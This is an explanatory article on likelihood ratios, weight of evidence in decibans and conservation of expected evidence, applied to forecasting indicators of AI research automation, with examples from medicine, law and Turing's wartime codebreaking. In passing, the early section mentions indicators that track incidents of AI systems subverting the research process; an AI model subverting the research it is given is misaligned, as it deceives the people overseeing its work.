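# Likelihood ratios as the measure of an AI indicator's diagnostic value

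## What does a likelihood ratio say about an AI indicator?

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Doctors use likelihood ratios to interpret medical tests, and forensic scientists use them to report on traces such as DNA. They also apply to forecasts about artificial intelligence, where people who expect very different futures need a way to work out how much the same evidence should change their views.

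Much of that evidence comes from indicators. An indicator is something people watch for clues about which future is coming, such as benchmark scores, investment or the share of research that machines do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of indicators for how far AI companies have automated their own research. These include the capital share of research spending, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process. The paper recommends watching the indicators in combination, since no single one tracks automation perfectly.

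A reading is one possible outcome of an indicator. If the indicator is whether an event happens by a certain date, "it has happened" and "it has not happened" are both readings. Rival scenarios are accounts of how AI will develop that cannot both be true, and we watch an indicator to decide between them.

### Two scenarios and one indicator

Take two rival scenarios about AI research:

- **Scenario F:** by the end of 2028, AI does nearly all AI research with little human steering.
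- **Scenario G:** AI improves, but human steering remains the bottleneck.

People in the field disagree about how much AI is speeding up AI research. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude's share of the company's merged code at 80% in May 2026. The evaluation organisation METR later estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding, "with substantial uncertainty". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its own model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research.

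Suppose both camps agree to watch one indicator: whether, by the end of 2027, most code changes at a leading lab need no human steering. "Yes" is the positive reading and "no" is the negative one. To use the indicator, a forecaster needs the likelihood of each reading, meaning its probability if a given scenario is true. The numbers below are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| | Likelihood under F | Likelihood under G | Likelihood ratio, F to G |
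|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reading | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Negative reading | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 |

Under F the positive reading is probable but far from certain, because the decisive progress might come only in 2028, or a cautious lab might keep people involved after it no longer needs them. Under G the positive reading is improbable but quite possible, because writing code is only part of research, and a lab could let AI make routine changes without human steering while people still choose which experiments to run.

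Each column adds up to 1, since the answer must be yes or no under either scenario. The rows don't have to add up to any particular total, because the 0.7 and the 0.2 are probabilities under different scenarios, and a forecaster can raise one without changing the other.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The ratio of 3.5 means that the positive reading is three and a half times as probable under F as under G. Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century British cleric Thomas Bayes, turns that into a change of belief. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of F against G are the probability of F divided by the probability of G, so a racehorse at 7 to 5 to win, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), has a 7 in 12 chance. Prior odds hold before the reading and posterior odds after it:

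posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The derivation takes two lines. Write P(F | R) for the probability of F given reading R, and P(R | F) for the probability of R given F. Then

P(F | R) = P(R | F) × P(F) / P(R)

P(G | R) = P(R | G) × P(G) / P(R)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(R) and leaves the rule. This helps because P(R) is the overall probability of the reading, across every way the future might go, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes as usually difficult or even impossible to assess. The forecaster only has to think about F and G, one at a time.

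If a forecaster initially gives F a probability of 1/3 and G a probability of 2/3, the prior odds of F to G are 1/3 divided by 2/3, or 0.5.

If the reading is positive, the posterior odds are 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the forecaster should now give F a probability of 1.75 / 2.75 ≈ 0.64.

If the reading is negative, the posterior odds are 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.1875, so the probability of F drops to 0.1875 / 1.1875 ≈ 16%.

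Counting gives the same answers and may be easier to trust. If there are 300 possible futures, 100 of type F and 200 of type G, the positive reading appears in 70 of the F futures and 40 of the G futures. So 70 of the 110 futures with a positive reading are F, or 64%. The negative reading appears in 30 F futures and 160 G futures, so 30 of those 190 are F, or 16%.

So the indicator is useful whichever way it comes out. A lab that still steers most of its code changes at the end of 2027 would be evidence for G, though slightly weaker evidence than the opposite reading would be for F: it divides the odds of F by about 2.7, where the positive reading multiplies them by 3.5. (Analysts often take the logarithm of the ratio, so that strengths in opposite directions are easy to compare.)

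### The wrong way round

People often confuse the likelihood P(R | F) with the posterior probability P(F | R), which looks and sounds similar. The terminology adds to the confusion, because in ordinary English "the likelihood of F" would mean the probability that F is true. The encyclopedia's entry on Bayes' theorem calls the statisticians' usage "unfortunate, but now unavoidable".

The two can differ widely, by a factor of about seven in the entry's example of American deaths in 2000. People aged 75 or over accounted for 57% of deaths that year, but only about 8% of people in that age group died.

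In the AI example, if the lab announces at the end of 2027 that most of its code changes need no steering, a commentator might reason that this had only a 20% chance of happening if human steering was still the bottleneck, so there is a 20% chance that human steering is still the bottleneck and an 80% chance of F. This confuses P(R | G), which is 20%, with P(G | R), which is 36%. The commentator has therefore overstated the probability of F by 16 points.

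The error is larger when F starts out less probable. A forecaster who gave F only 10% has prior odds of 1/9 and posterior odds of about 0.39, and should end at 28%. The commentator's argument would still give 80%, because it ignores the prior. A similar mistake is to read the 0.7 in the table as the probability of F after a positive reading. With a prior of one third, the true probability is 64%, which happens to be close to 0.7 and makes the mistake harder to notice. Other priors can give very different results.

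Lawyers call the commentator's mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and evidence*, discuss an example from the trial of Sally Clark, whom prosecutors in England accused of killing her two babies. An expert medical witness testified that the probability of both babies dying from natural causes was one in 73 million. Even if that figure had been sound, the probability that Clark was innocent would have been far higher, because it is also extremely rare for a mother to kill two of her babies. The jury needed to compare the two explanations. Clark spent three years in prison before an appeal court overturned her conviction.

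### The same arithmetic in a clinic

Medicine has used this method for a long time, under other names. A test's sensitivity is the proportion of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the proportion of people without it who test negative. Treat F as the disease and the code-change indicator has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. The two likelihood ratios are then

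positive ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5

negative ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375

*Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a laser scan for glaucoma with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97%. Its positive ratio is 0.6 / 0.03 = 20, which is excellent. But only about 2.5% of people over 40 in south India have the type of glaucoma in question, so if the doctor knows nothing else about a patient, the prior odds are roughly 1 to 39. A positive scan raises the probability to about 34%, so the patient probably still does not have glaucoma. (Parikh and colleagues round the prior odds up and get 38%.)

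Their guide to interpreting ratios classes anything above 10 as a "large and often conclusive" increase, and anything from 2 to 5 as small. On that scale the AI indicator, with a ratio of 3.5, is a weak test. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* reports similar figures for a computer-read heart trace, a positive ratio of 3.85 and a negative ratio of 0.26, and considers it insufficient for a diagnosis on its own. These labels describe only the test, and the final probability also depends on the starting probability. The AI indicator's "small" ratio raised the probability of F from 33% to 64%, while the "conclusive" ratio of 20 left the probability of glaucoma at about one in three.

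A clinic can work out a test's sensitivity by trying it on several hundred people whose condition it knows. We can't work out an AI indicator's sensitivity this way, because we don't have several hundred completed futures to check it against.

### What the ratio leaves out

The likelihood ratio is designed to exclude the prior. In the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, *Class Likelihood Ratios to measure classification performance* trains a program to detect a simulated disease in a population where half the people have it, then applies the program to populations where the share ranges from about 20% to about 90%. The positive likelihood ratio stays between 4.2 and 4.5.

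This is what makes the ratio useful to people who disagree. They can argue about how probable a reading would be under F and under G without first settling how probable F is. What they cannot expect is to agree afterwards:

| Probability of F before | After a positive reading | After a negative reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 4% |
| 33% | 64% | 16% |
| 80% | 93% | 60% |

The forecasters who started at 10% and 80% accept the same likelihoods, but after a positive reading they are still 65 percentage points apart. The optimist about automation began with odds 36 times the sceptic's, and because the reading multiplies both forecasters' odds by 3.5, that factor stays the same. Evidence brings their probabilities close together only if it is strong enough to push both towards the same end of the scale. Moving the sceptic from 10% to 90% would take a likelihood ratio of 81, which would move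 the optimist to 99.7%.

The ratio also leaves out any scenario other than F and G, such as governments halting frontier AI development in 2028. If that third scenario has a prior of 10%, with F at 30% and G at 60%, and a positive reading has a likelihood of 0.5 under it, the odds of F against G after a positive reading are still 1.75. But the probability of F is 55%, instead of the 64% that results from assuming either F or G must be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inductive logic points out that a probability calculated from a list of rival hypotheses is an upper limit if the list might be incomplete.

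The critical blog post *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014) lists three questions that the statistician Richard Royall separated: what to believe, how to act, and whether some data are evidence for a claim. The likelihood ratio addresses the question about evidence. Deciding what to believe also requires a prior, and deciding how to act requires some idea of how bad the possible mistakes would be.

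*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises the question of what value of the research automation metrics proposed by Chan and colleagues would indicate too much risk. No likelihood ratio can supply that threshold. Suppose a regulator can prepare for F at a cost of 1 unit, that preparation fully prevents the damage, and that being caught unprepared would cost 10 units. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the probability of F is above 10%. With a prior of one third, the regulator should prepare after either a positive reading (64%) or a negative one (16%), so there is no reason to wait until the end of 2027 for the result. If being caught unprepared would cost only 2 units, the threshold rises to 50%, and the regulator should prepare only after a positive reading.

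## How is weight of evidence measured, and why on a logarithmic scale?

Likelihood ratios are lopsided. Every ratio that favours G falls between 0 and 1, while a ratio that favours F can be anything above 1. Taking logarithms removes the lopsidedness. Weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, usually in a unit called the deciban:

weight of evidence in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

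The positive reading of the code-change indicator has a ratio of 3.5, which gives a weight of 5.4 decibans in favour of F. The negative reading has a ratio of 0.375, which gives a weight of −4.3 decibans, or 4.3 decibans in favour of G. A reading with a ratio of 1 has a weight of zero.

### Adding up scores at Bletchley Park

Alan Turing introduced the deciban at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. He ran Hut 8, the section that attacked the German navy's Enigma cipher machine, and I. J. Good joined him there in May 1941. Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, explains that German operators fitted the machine with three wheels from a set of eight, which allowed 336 arrangements. The Bombe, the codebreakers' search machine, took about 20 minutes to test each arrangement, so a single Bombe needed 112 hours to test them all. Turing invented a pencil-and-paper method, Banburismus,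 that could often identify the right-hand wheel and cut the number of arrangements to 42.

The method depended on finding stretches of two messages that operators had enciphered with the machine in the same position. The codebreakers punched messages onto sheets of paper and slid one sheet against another to compare them, as Sale explains in *Bigrams, Trigrams and Naval Enigma*. If the machine had been in the same position for both stretches, the same letter appeared in the same place in both about once in every 17 letters, compared with about once in 26 otherwise.

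Each pair of letters was therefore a small piece of evidence. A coincidence had a likelihood ratio of 26/17, or about 1.5, which is 1.8 decibans. A failure to coincide counted very slightly against a match, at about −0.09 decibans. Adding 200 such scores by hand is much easier than multiplying 200 ratios. Enigma messages had at most 200 letters, and over that length a true match scores only about 4 decibans on average, so Turing needed something better than counting single letters. He gave extra credit for runs of several coinciding letters.

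Turing called the likelihood ratio the "factor in favour" of a hypothesis. In *Weight of Evidence* (1985), Good recalls telling him that this was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem, and Turing replied, "I suppose so." A factor of 10 was worth one ban, named after the town of Banbury, where printers produced the sheets, and a deciban was a tenth of a ban. The philosopher C. S. Peirce had used the term "weight of evidence" for a special case of the same quantity in 1878, though Turing did not know it, according to Good's *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (1979).

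The codebreakers at first recorded scores to one decimal place, such as 3.6. Good suggested counting in half-decibans and rounding to the nearest whole number, after calculating that this would lose little information. Most scores became single digits, and Zabell reports that the change halved the time Banburismus took.

Turing's wartime paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), which remained secret until 2012, illustrates the method with an example. We want to know whether a man died of heart failure, given that he died in bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. Using statistics that he describes as "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate", Turing scores these facts at 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans in favour of heart failure, or 18.1 in total. The scores can be added because he assumes the facts are independent once we know the cause of death.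 One man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds are 1/4, or −6 decibans. Adding this to 18.1 gives 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

### Reading the scale

A few values are enough for most purposes:

| Likelihood ratio | Decibans (rounded) | Raises a probability of 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| 5/4 | 1 | 56% |
| 2 | 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 6 | 80% |
| 5 | 7 | 83% |
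| 10 | 10 | 91% |
| 20 | 13 | 95% |
| 100 | 20 | 99% |

Ratios below 1 have the same weights with a minus sign, so a ratio of 1/2 is about −3 decibans.

Odds go on the scale too, and Bayes' rule becomes an addition:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + weight of evidence

The forecaster who gives F a probability of one third starts at −3.0 decibans. A positive reading adds 5.4, bringing the total to +2.4. The odds of the sceptic at 10% and the optimist at 80% differ by a factor of 36, or 15.6 decibans, and any reading leaves that gap unchanged. Raising the sceptic to 90% would take 19.1 decibans, which would require four independent positive readings of 5.4 decibans each.

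Turing named the deciban by analogy with the decibel, which is about the smallest difference in loudness that people can hear. Good claims that a deciban is likewise about the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can perceive, and his 1979 article gives the limit as "a deciban or half-deciban". This suggests that these figures need not be more precise than that. One deciban is a likelihood ratio of about 5/4, enough to move a forecaster from 50% to 56%, or from 75% to 79%.

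Good offers the analogy without experimental evidence, but the claim is plausible. Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, notes that someone who puts the chance of rain at 75% must concede that 74% or 76% would be just as rational. Each of those differs from 75% by about a quarter of a deciban. For AI indicators, where the likelihoods are rough judgements, it makes sense to round to the nearest deciban rather than argue over whether a ratio is 3.5 or 3.7.

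### Why it has to be a logarithm

Convenience in arithmetic is one reason to take logarithms. Good also argues that nothing else could properly deserve the name "weight of evidence". His argument starts from three requirements:

1. The weight of a reading depends only on its likelihoods under the two hypotheses. In a trial, what matters is how probable the evidence would be if the accused were guilty and how probable it would be if the accused were innocent.
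2. The posterior probability depends only on the prior probability and the weight. From the same prior, a heavier weight in favour of a hypothesis should lead to a higher posterior.
3. Weights add up, as they do on a pair of scales.

If two readings have the same likelihood ratio, Bayes' rule gives the same posterior after either one from any given prior. A reading with more weight would have to give a higher posterior from the same prior, so the two must have the same weight. Weight therefore depends only on the likelihood ratio, and it increases with the ratio.

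Now suppose two readings arrive one after the other, with ratios r and s, where s takes account of what the earlier reading has already revealed. The ratio for the pair is r × s. If w is the weight that belongs to a ratio, adding up requires that

w(r × s) = w(r) + w(s)

Weights add when likelihood ratios multiply, so if a ratio of 10 has a weight of 10, a ratio of 100 has a weight of 20 and a ratio of 1,000 has a weight of 30. The square root of 10, about 3.16, has a weight of 5, because two readings of that strength combine to give a ratio of 10. The same reasoning fixes the weight of every fractional power of 10. Since weight always increases with the ratio, the values in between are fixed too, and the only function that fits is 10 × log₁₀(ratio). A different unit would multiply all the weights by a constant.

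The requirement most open to dispute is that the prior has no place in the weight. Other measures of support let it in.

### Differences and quotients

The most obvious alternative is to subtract the prior probability from the posterior. Another is to divide the posterior by the prior. Here is what each gives for the same positive reading, for forecasters with different priors:

| Probability of F before | After | Difference | Quotient | Weight |
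|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 18 points | 2.8 | 5.4 decibans |
| 33% | 64% | 30 points | 1.9 | 5.4 decibans |
| 80% | 93% | 13 points | 1.2 | 5.4 decibans |

Good uses three examples to reject the difference between the initial and final probabilities as a measure of weight of evidence. Raising a probability from 1/2 to 3/4 and raising it from 3/4 to 1 both add 1/4, but the first takes a likelihood ratio of only 3, while the second requires proof. A reading that added 1/4 to a probability of 0.9 would raise it to 1.15, which is impossible. He says a similar objection applies to the quotient of the two probabilities. For example, a quotient of 1.5 takes 1/2 to 3/4 and 2/3 to certainty, and would take 0.9 to 1.35.

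Not all philosophers have accepted this. Milne (1996) argued from five requirements that the logarithm of the posterior probability divided by the prior is, in the words of his title, "the One True Measure of Confirmation". Huber (2008), in *Milne's Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure*, showed that a slight change to the argument gives the logarithm of the likelihood ratio instead.

It is easier to see what is at stake in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation, which matches each measure to a principle:

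- **The difference** follows if a reading supports "F or X" more than it supports F alone exactly when the reading makes X more probable, where X is some further scenario incompatible with F.
- **The quotient** follows if a reading supports F more than X exactly when it is more probable under F than under X.
- **The likelihood ratio** follows if the support a reading gives to F is unaffected by other readings that are independent of it once we assume F or assume its negation.

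Each principle sounds reasonable, but no two are compatible, given some basic assumptions that all the measures share. The principle behind the likelihood ratio is the most useful for anyone who watches several indicators, because it lets them score each independent indicator once and add the scores in any order. If they used the difference, the value of a reading would depend on which readings came before it.

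Vassend also argues that comparing degrees of support is meaningful only if a small change in someone's probabilities has the same effect on the measure everywhere on the scale. He argues that the size of a "small" change in a probability x should be proportional to x(1 − x), which makes it tiny near 0 and 1. On that assumption, only the logarithm of the likelihood ratio meets the requirement, though he leaves open the possibility that no measure of support is good enough for such comparisons.

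The difference is still a better measure of how much a reading changed someone's mind. A reading with a ratio of 1,000 might raise a scenario's probability from one in a billion to about one in a million. That is 30 decibans of evidence, but it would change almost nobody's plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several philosophers who similarly hold that different measures capture different kinds of support. It reports much less sympathy for the quotient, which it says faces compelling objections.

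The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld put a sharper objection to Good, which the 1985 survey prints with Good's reply. In Seidenfeld's example, two linked coins land on opposite sides 90% of the time, both heads 5% of the time and both tails 5% of the time. Once the first coin lands heads, "both coins are heads" and "the second coin is heads" amount to the same claim. Yet that result counts in favour of "both coins are heads", whose odds rise from 1/19 to 1/9, and against "the second coin is heads", whose odds fall from 1 to 1/9. Seidenfeld asked how the same evidence can count both for and against the same claim.

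Good answered that the claims differed before the coin landed and started with different odds. Weight measures the change in odds, and both claims correctly finish at 1/9. His reply seems right because evidence can support a claim that remains improbable, as with the glaucoma scan.

### The average ratio for a false scenario is 1

Turing noticed that if a hypothesis is false, the expected factor in its favour is exactly 1. "Expected" here means the average over the possible readings, each counted according to its probability. If G is true, the average for the code-change indicator is

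0.2 × 3.5 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1

The proof is short. For each reading R, the average includes the term

P(R | G) × P(R | F) / P(R | G) = P(R | F)

The P(R | G) cancels, and the probabilities of all the readings under F add up to 1. (If F allows a reading that G rules out completely, that reading drops out of the sum and the average is below 1.)

Forecasters can use this to check their figures, particularly if they judge ratios directly, which Good thinks people may find easier. Suppose a forecaster gives a positive reading a 20% chance under G, and judges the ratios to be 5 for a positive reading and 0.5 for a negative one. The average under G is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 instead of 1, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. If the positive reading does have a 20% chance under G, its ratio cannot be more than 5, and it can only be 5 if the reading is certain under F.

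Statisticians use the same check on software that calculates Bayes factors. They simulate data under one model and see whether the Bayes factors for the other model average 1. Okada (2026) warns in *Optimality of the Half-Order Exponent in the Turing–Good Identities for Bayes Factors* that a few very large factors can dominate the average and make the check unreliable.

The theorem also limits how often evidence can mislead. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, explain this limit as a bet. A ticket costs $1 and pays out the likelihood ratio in dollars. If G is true, the ticket pays $1 on average, so buyers can't expect to make a profit. Even if someone keeps spending the winnings on new tickets, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20.

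For someone following a series of indicators, the running total of winnings is the combined likelihood ratio. If G is true and the likelihoods under G are right, the chance that the evidence for F ever reaches 13 decibans is at most 5%. This holds even for a commentator who checks the score every week and plans to announce F as soon as the evidence looks convincing. The limit applies only if the commentator counts every reading, including the unremarkable ones, and judges each in light of the earlier ones.

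### The average weight for the true scenario is never negative

An average ratio of 1 might suggest that, when G is true, the indicator tells us nothing on average. Weights give a different picture. If G is true, the average weight in favour of F is

0.2 × 5.4 + 0.8 × (−4.3) ≈ −2.3 decibans

So the indicator favours G by 2.3 decibans on average. If F is true, it favours F by an average of 0.7 × 5.4 + 0.3 × (−4.3) ≈ 2.5 decibans. Turing showed that, in general, the expected weight in favour of the true hypothesis is never negative, and that it is zero only if every possible reading has a ratio of 1.

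One way to prove it starts from the fact that the natural logarithm of any positive number x is at most x − 1, with equality only when x is 1. If G is true, the average logarithm of the ratio for F is therefore at most the average ratio minus 1, which is at most zero by the previous theorem. The average weight for F cannot be positive, so the average weight for G cannot be negative. Swapping F and G proves the case where F is true, and changing from natural logarithms to decibans multiplies every weight by the same positive constant.

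Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* concludes that, ignoring the cost of obtaining it, looking at new evidence can never be wrong in expectation. This depends on the forecaster's likelihoods being right. Suppose G is true and a positive reading has a probability of 0.6 under G, instead of the 0.2 in the table, because routine code turns out to be easy to automate. A forecaster who still uses the old ratios will on average add 0.6 × 5.4 − 0.4 × 4.3 ≈ 1.6 decibans in favour of F, which is false. Further indicators with the same kind of error would increase the forecaster's confidence in F.

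Even with the right likelihoods, the weight of evidence can vary widely around its average. Turing studied the case where the total weight follows a bell curve, as it roughly does when the evidence consists of many small independent pieces. The standard deviation in decibans is then about three times the square root of the average weight. In Good's example, the evidence is expected to favour the truth by 16 decibans on average, a ratio of 40. It has a one in six chance of coming to less than 4 decibans, a ratio of 2.5, and about one chance in 740 of favouring the false hypothesis by a ratio of more than 100.

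## Why does a reading that every scenario predicts change nothing?

AI systems set new benchmark records so often that people with opposite views of AI's future all expect more. Suppose forecasters watch whether any AI system beats the record on a well-known benchmark during 2027. They might give a new record a probability of 0.97 under F, where AI soon does nearly all AI research, and 0.95 under G, where human steering remains the bottleneck. The likelihood ratio is 0.97 / 0.95, or about 1.02.

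The earlier example had 300 possible futures, 100 of type F and 200 of type G. A new record appears in 97 of the F futures and 190 of the G futures. When it arrives, the forecaster can rule out 3 F futures and 10 G futures, which raises F's share only from 33.3% to 33.8% (97 of the remaining 287). Evidence shifts the odds only if it rules out a larger share of one scenario's futures than of the other's. A reading that was certain under both scenarios would rule out no futures, so the odds would stay the same.

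A year without a record would be more informative. Its likelihoods are 0.03 and 0.05, so the ratio is 0.6, and the probability of F would drop to 23%.

A reading can also be improbable under both scenarios and still be strong evidence. Suppose a leading lab dismisses most of its human researchers by the end of 2027 because AI does their work. This is unlikely even under F, since a lab could have many reasons to keep its staff. But if the probability is 0.02 under F and 0.001 under G, the ratio is 20.

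| Reading | Under F | Under G | Ratio | Decibans | Moves F from 33.3% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New record | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.1 | 33.8% |
| No new record | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.6 | −2.2 | 23.1% |
| Mass dismissal | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 13.0 | 90.9% |
| No mass dismissal | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.98 | −0.1 | 32.9% |

### Probable, surprising and diagnostic

A reading is probable under a scenario if its likelihood under that scenario is high. It is surprising if the forecaster gave it a low overall probability, which is the average of its likelihoods under all the scenarios, weighted by how much the forecaster believed each one. It is diagnostic if its likelihoods under rival scenarios differ by a large factor.

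A fire that destroys a huge data centre would surprise everybody, but if its probability is 1% under both F and G, it gives no evidence about which is true.

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (July 2026), the podcast host Rob Wiblin sorted the year's evidence by whether it had changed his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The length of software task that AI can complete had been doubling about every four months. Wiblin found this impressive but did not count it as an update, because he had expected it.

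Unless a forecaster was almost certain that a trend would continue, seeing it continue can still be diagnostic. Suppose a forecaster gives fast progress an 80% chance, and gives the trend a 90% chance of continuing if progress is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. Overall, they give the trend a 78% chance of continuing. If it does, their probability of fast progress should rise to 92%. Lewis (2023) argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that forecasters should still update on evidence they expected, unless they were certain of it.

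In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book based on articles he wrote for CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) compares evidence with little diagnostic value to a high temperature. A doctor can tell from the temperature that a patient is ill, but not which illness the patient has. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he observes that most of the evidence for an analyst's favourite explanation usually fits the other explanations too, and he advises analysts to delete items with no diagnostic value.

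A reading of an AI indicator can be consistent with both scenarios and still favour one of them, as the positive reading of the code-change indicator does with its ratio of 3.5. An indicator can also be worth keeping even if its most probable reading has a ratio near 1. Forecasters learn almost nothing from the benchmark indicator if a record arrives, but they learn something useful if one does not.

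### One reading raises the probability, so the other must lower it

The forecaster who gives F a probability of one third expects a positive reading of the code-change indicator with a probability of 110/300, or 37%. It would raise F to 64%. The negative reading has a probability of 63% and would lower F to 16%. The average of these two results is

0.367 × 0.636 + 0.633 × 0.158 = 0.233 + 0.100 = 0.333

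which is where the forecaster started. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave this rule its name: the expected posterior must equal the prior. The proof takes one line, because F must come true either with the reading R or without it:

P(F | R) × P(R) + P(F | not R) × P(not R) = P(F and R) + P(F and not R) = P(F)

The possible gain and loss therefore balance when each is multiplied by its probability. Here a 37% chance of gaining 30 points balances a 63% chance of losing 17.5. This means a reading the forecaster strongly expects can't raise F by much. The benchmark record has an overall probability of about 96%, so even if it were certain under F, it could raise F only from 33.3% to 34.8%.

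This is consistent with Turing's result that evidence favours the truth on average, because his average assumes a particular scenario is true. If F is true, the indicator raises the forecaster's probability of F to 49% on average, and if G is true, the average is 25%. The forecaster doesn't know which is true, so their expected probability is one third of 49% plus two thirds of 25%, which is 33%.

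Yudkowsky shows what happens when people ignore the rule by citing Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. A wicked life counted as proof of the accused's guilt, but so did a good life, because witches supposedly try to appear virtuous. Fear in prison also counted as proof, as did a lack of fear.

People can make the same mistake when they argue about AI. A commentator might take a leap in published scores as a sign that AI will soon automate research, and take flat scores as a sign that the labs are hiding their best models, so AI will soon automate research. Either inference might be right, but not both. Sceptics make a similar mistake if they treat poor scores as proof of a stall and good scores as proof only that a lab trained its model on the test. If a good score is equally probable whether or not progress has stalled,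 a poor score must be too, so anyone who would have dismissed a good score as meaningless has to dismiss a poor one as well.

Forecasters should score both possible readings before either arrives. This takes only two numbers, the probability of "yes" under each scenario, because subtracting each from one gives the probability of "no". A forecaster who waits will see only one reading, and may never notice that they would have counted the other in favour of the same scenario.

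### Drifting without news

Conservation of expected evidence fixes only the average of the possible updated probabilities. Our forecaster thinks the probability of F is more likely to fall than rise, since the negative reading has a 63% chance. This is rational because the possible rise is larger than the possible fall. Lewis argues that this is why sensible forecasts often move gradually in one direction, especially on questions about whether something will happen by a deadline.

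Suppose that, under each scenario, the monthly chance of reaching the code-change milestone stays constant until the lab reaches it. If the lab hasn't reached it halfway to the deadline, F falls from 33% to 23%. If it still hasn't by the deadline, F falls to 16%. The forecaster lowers the estimate each month that passes without news.

Each quiet month is a reading with a likelihood ratio slightly below 1. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives an example. One theory holds that each new type of weapon sent to Ukraine has a 2% chance of leading Vladimir Putin to launch a tactical nuclear weapon, and a rival theory puts the chance at zero. Someone who starts out giving each theory a 50% chance should still give the dangerous one 48.5% after three new weapons and no nuclear strike. About 35 new weapons without a strike would bring that down to a third. If someone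 warns that each new AI model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, three uneventful releases are only about 0.3 decibans of evidence against the warning.

Conservation of expected evidence also limits how far people can expect to change their minds. Carlsmith points out in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that nobody should think their probability for something is more than 50% likely to double later, or more than 10% likely to rise tenfold. Suppose someone gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 1% but sees a 20% chance of eventually raising it to 10%. Their expected future probability is at least 2%, so 1% is already too low.

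Real forecasters tend to change their probabilities too much. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) used conservation to build a test of this. They square each change in a forecaster's probability p and add up the squares. For a rational forecaster, the total should on average equal the fall in p(1 − p), which measures uncertainty and is largest at 50%. Among more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, they found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. In their model, this excess occurs when people overreact to new evidence or give too little weight to what they already believed.

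### Adding a third scenario

Now add a stall scenario, in which AI stops improving much. Labs could still learn to use existing models better, so suppose the code-change milestone has a likelihood of 0.2 under the stall, the same as under G.

| | Before | Likelihood of positive reading | After positive reading | After negative reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 30% | 0.7 | 60% | 14% |
| G | 50% | 0.2 | 29% | 62% |
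| Stall | 20% | 0.2 | 11% | 25% |

The indicator separates F from the other two scenarios, with a ratio of 3.5 against each. Its ratio between G and the stall is 1, so G remains two and a half times as probable as the stall whatever the reading. Two people who both reject F but disagree about whether AI is still improving would learn nothing from the indicator about their dispute.

If a new benchmark record has a likelihood of 0.95 under G but only 0.4 under the stall, it favours G over the stall by a factor of 0.95 / 0.4, or about 2.4. The same reading that barely separates F from G provides 3.8 decibans of evidence here. A reading's diagnostic value always depends on which two scenarios are being compared, so an indicator that fails to separate one pair may work well for another.

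With three scenarios, a single ratio of F against everything else depends on the priors, because "everything else" is a mixture of G and the stall. Its likelihood is an average of theirs, weighted by how probable each one is. With the priors in the table, a new record has a likelihood of 0.79 if F is false, which gives a ratio of 1.2. Someone who gave the stall 50% and G 20% would get 1.7. People who disagree about the priors should therefore score the scenarios in pairs.

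### Where to put the threshold

Forecasters can often make an indicator more useful by moving its threshold or its date. This table compares the code-change indicator (over 50% by the end of 2027) with four alternatives, again with invented likelihoods:

| Share needing no steering | Deadline | Yes under F | Yes under G | Weight of "yes" | Weight of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 25% | End of 2027 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 | −6.0 |
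| Over 50% | End of 2027 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 5.4 | −4.3 |
| Over 90% | End of 2027 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 11.8 | −1.5 |
| Over 50% | Mid-2027 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 7.0 | −1.3 |
| Over 50% | End of 2028 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 4.5 | −15.1 |

(Weights are in decibans in favour of F.)

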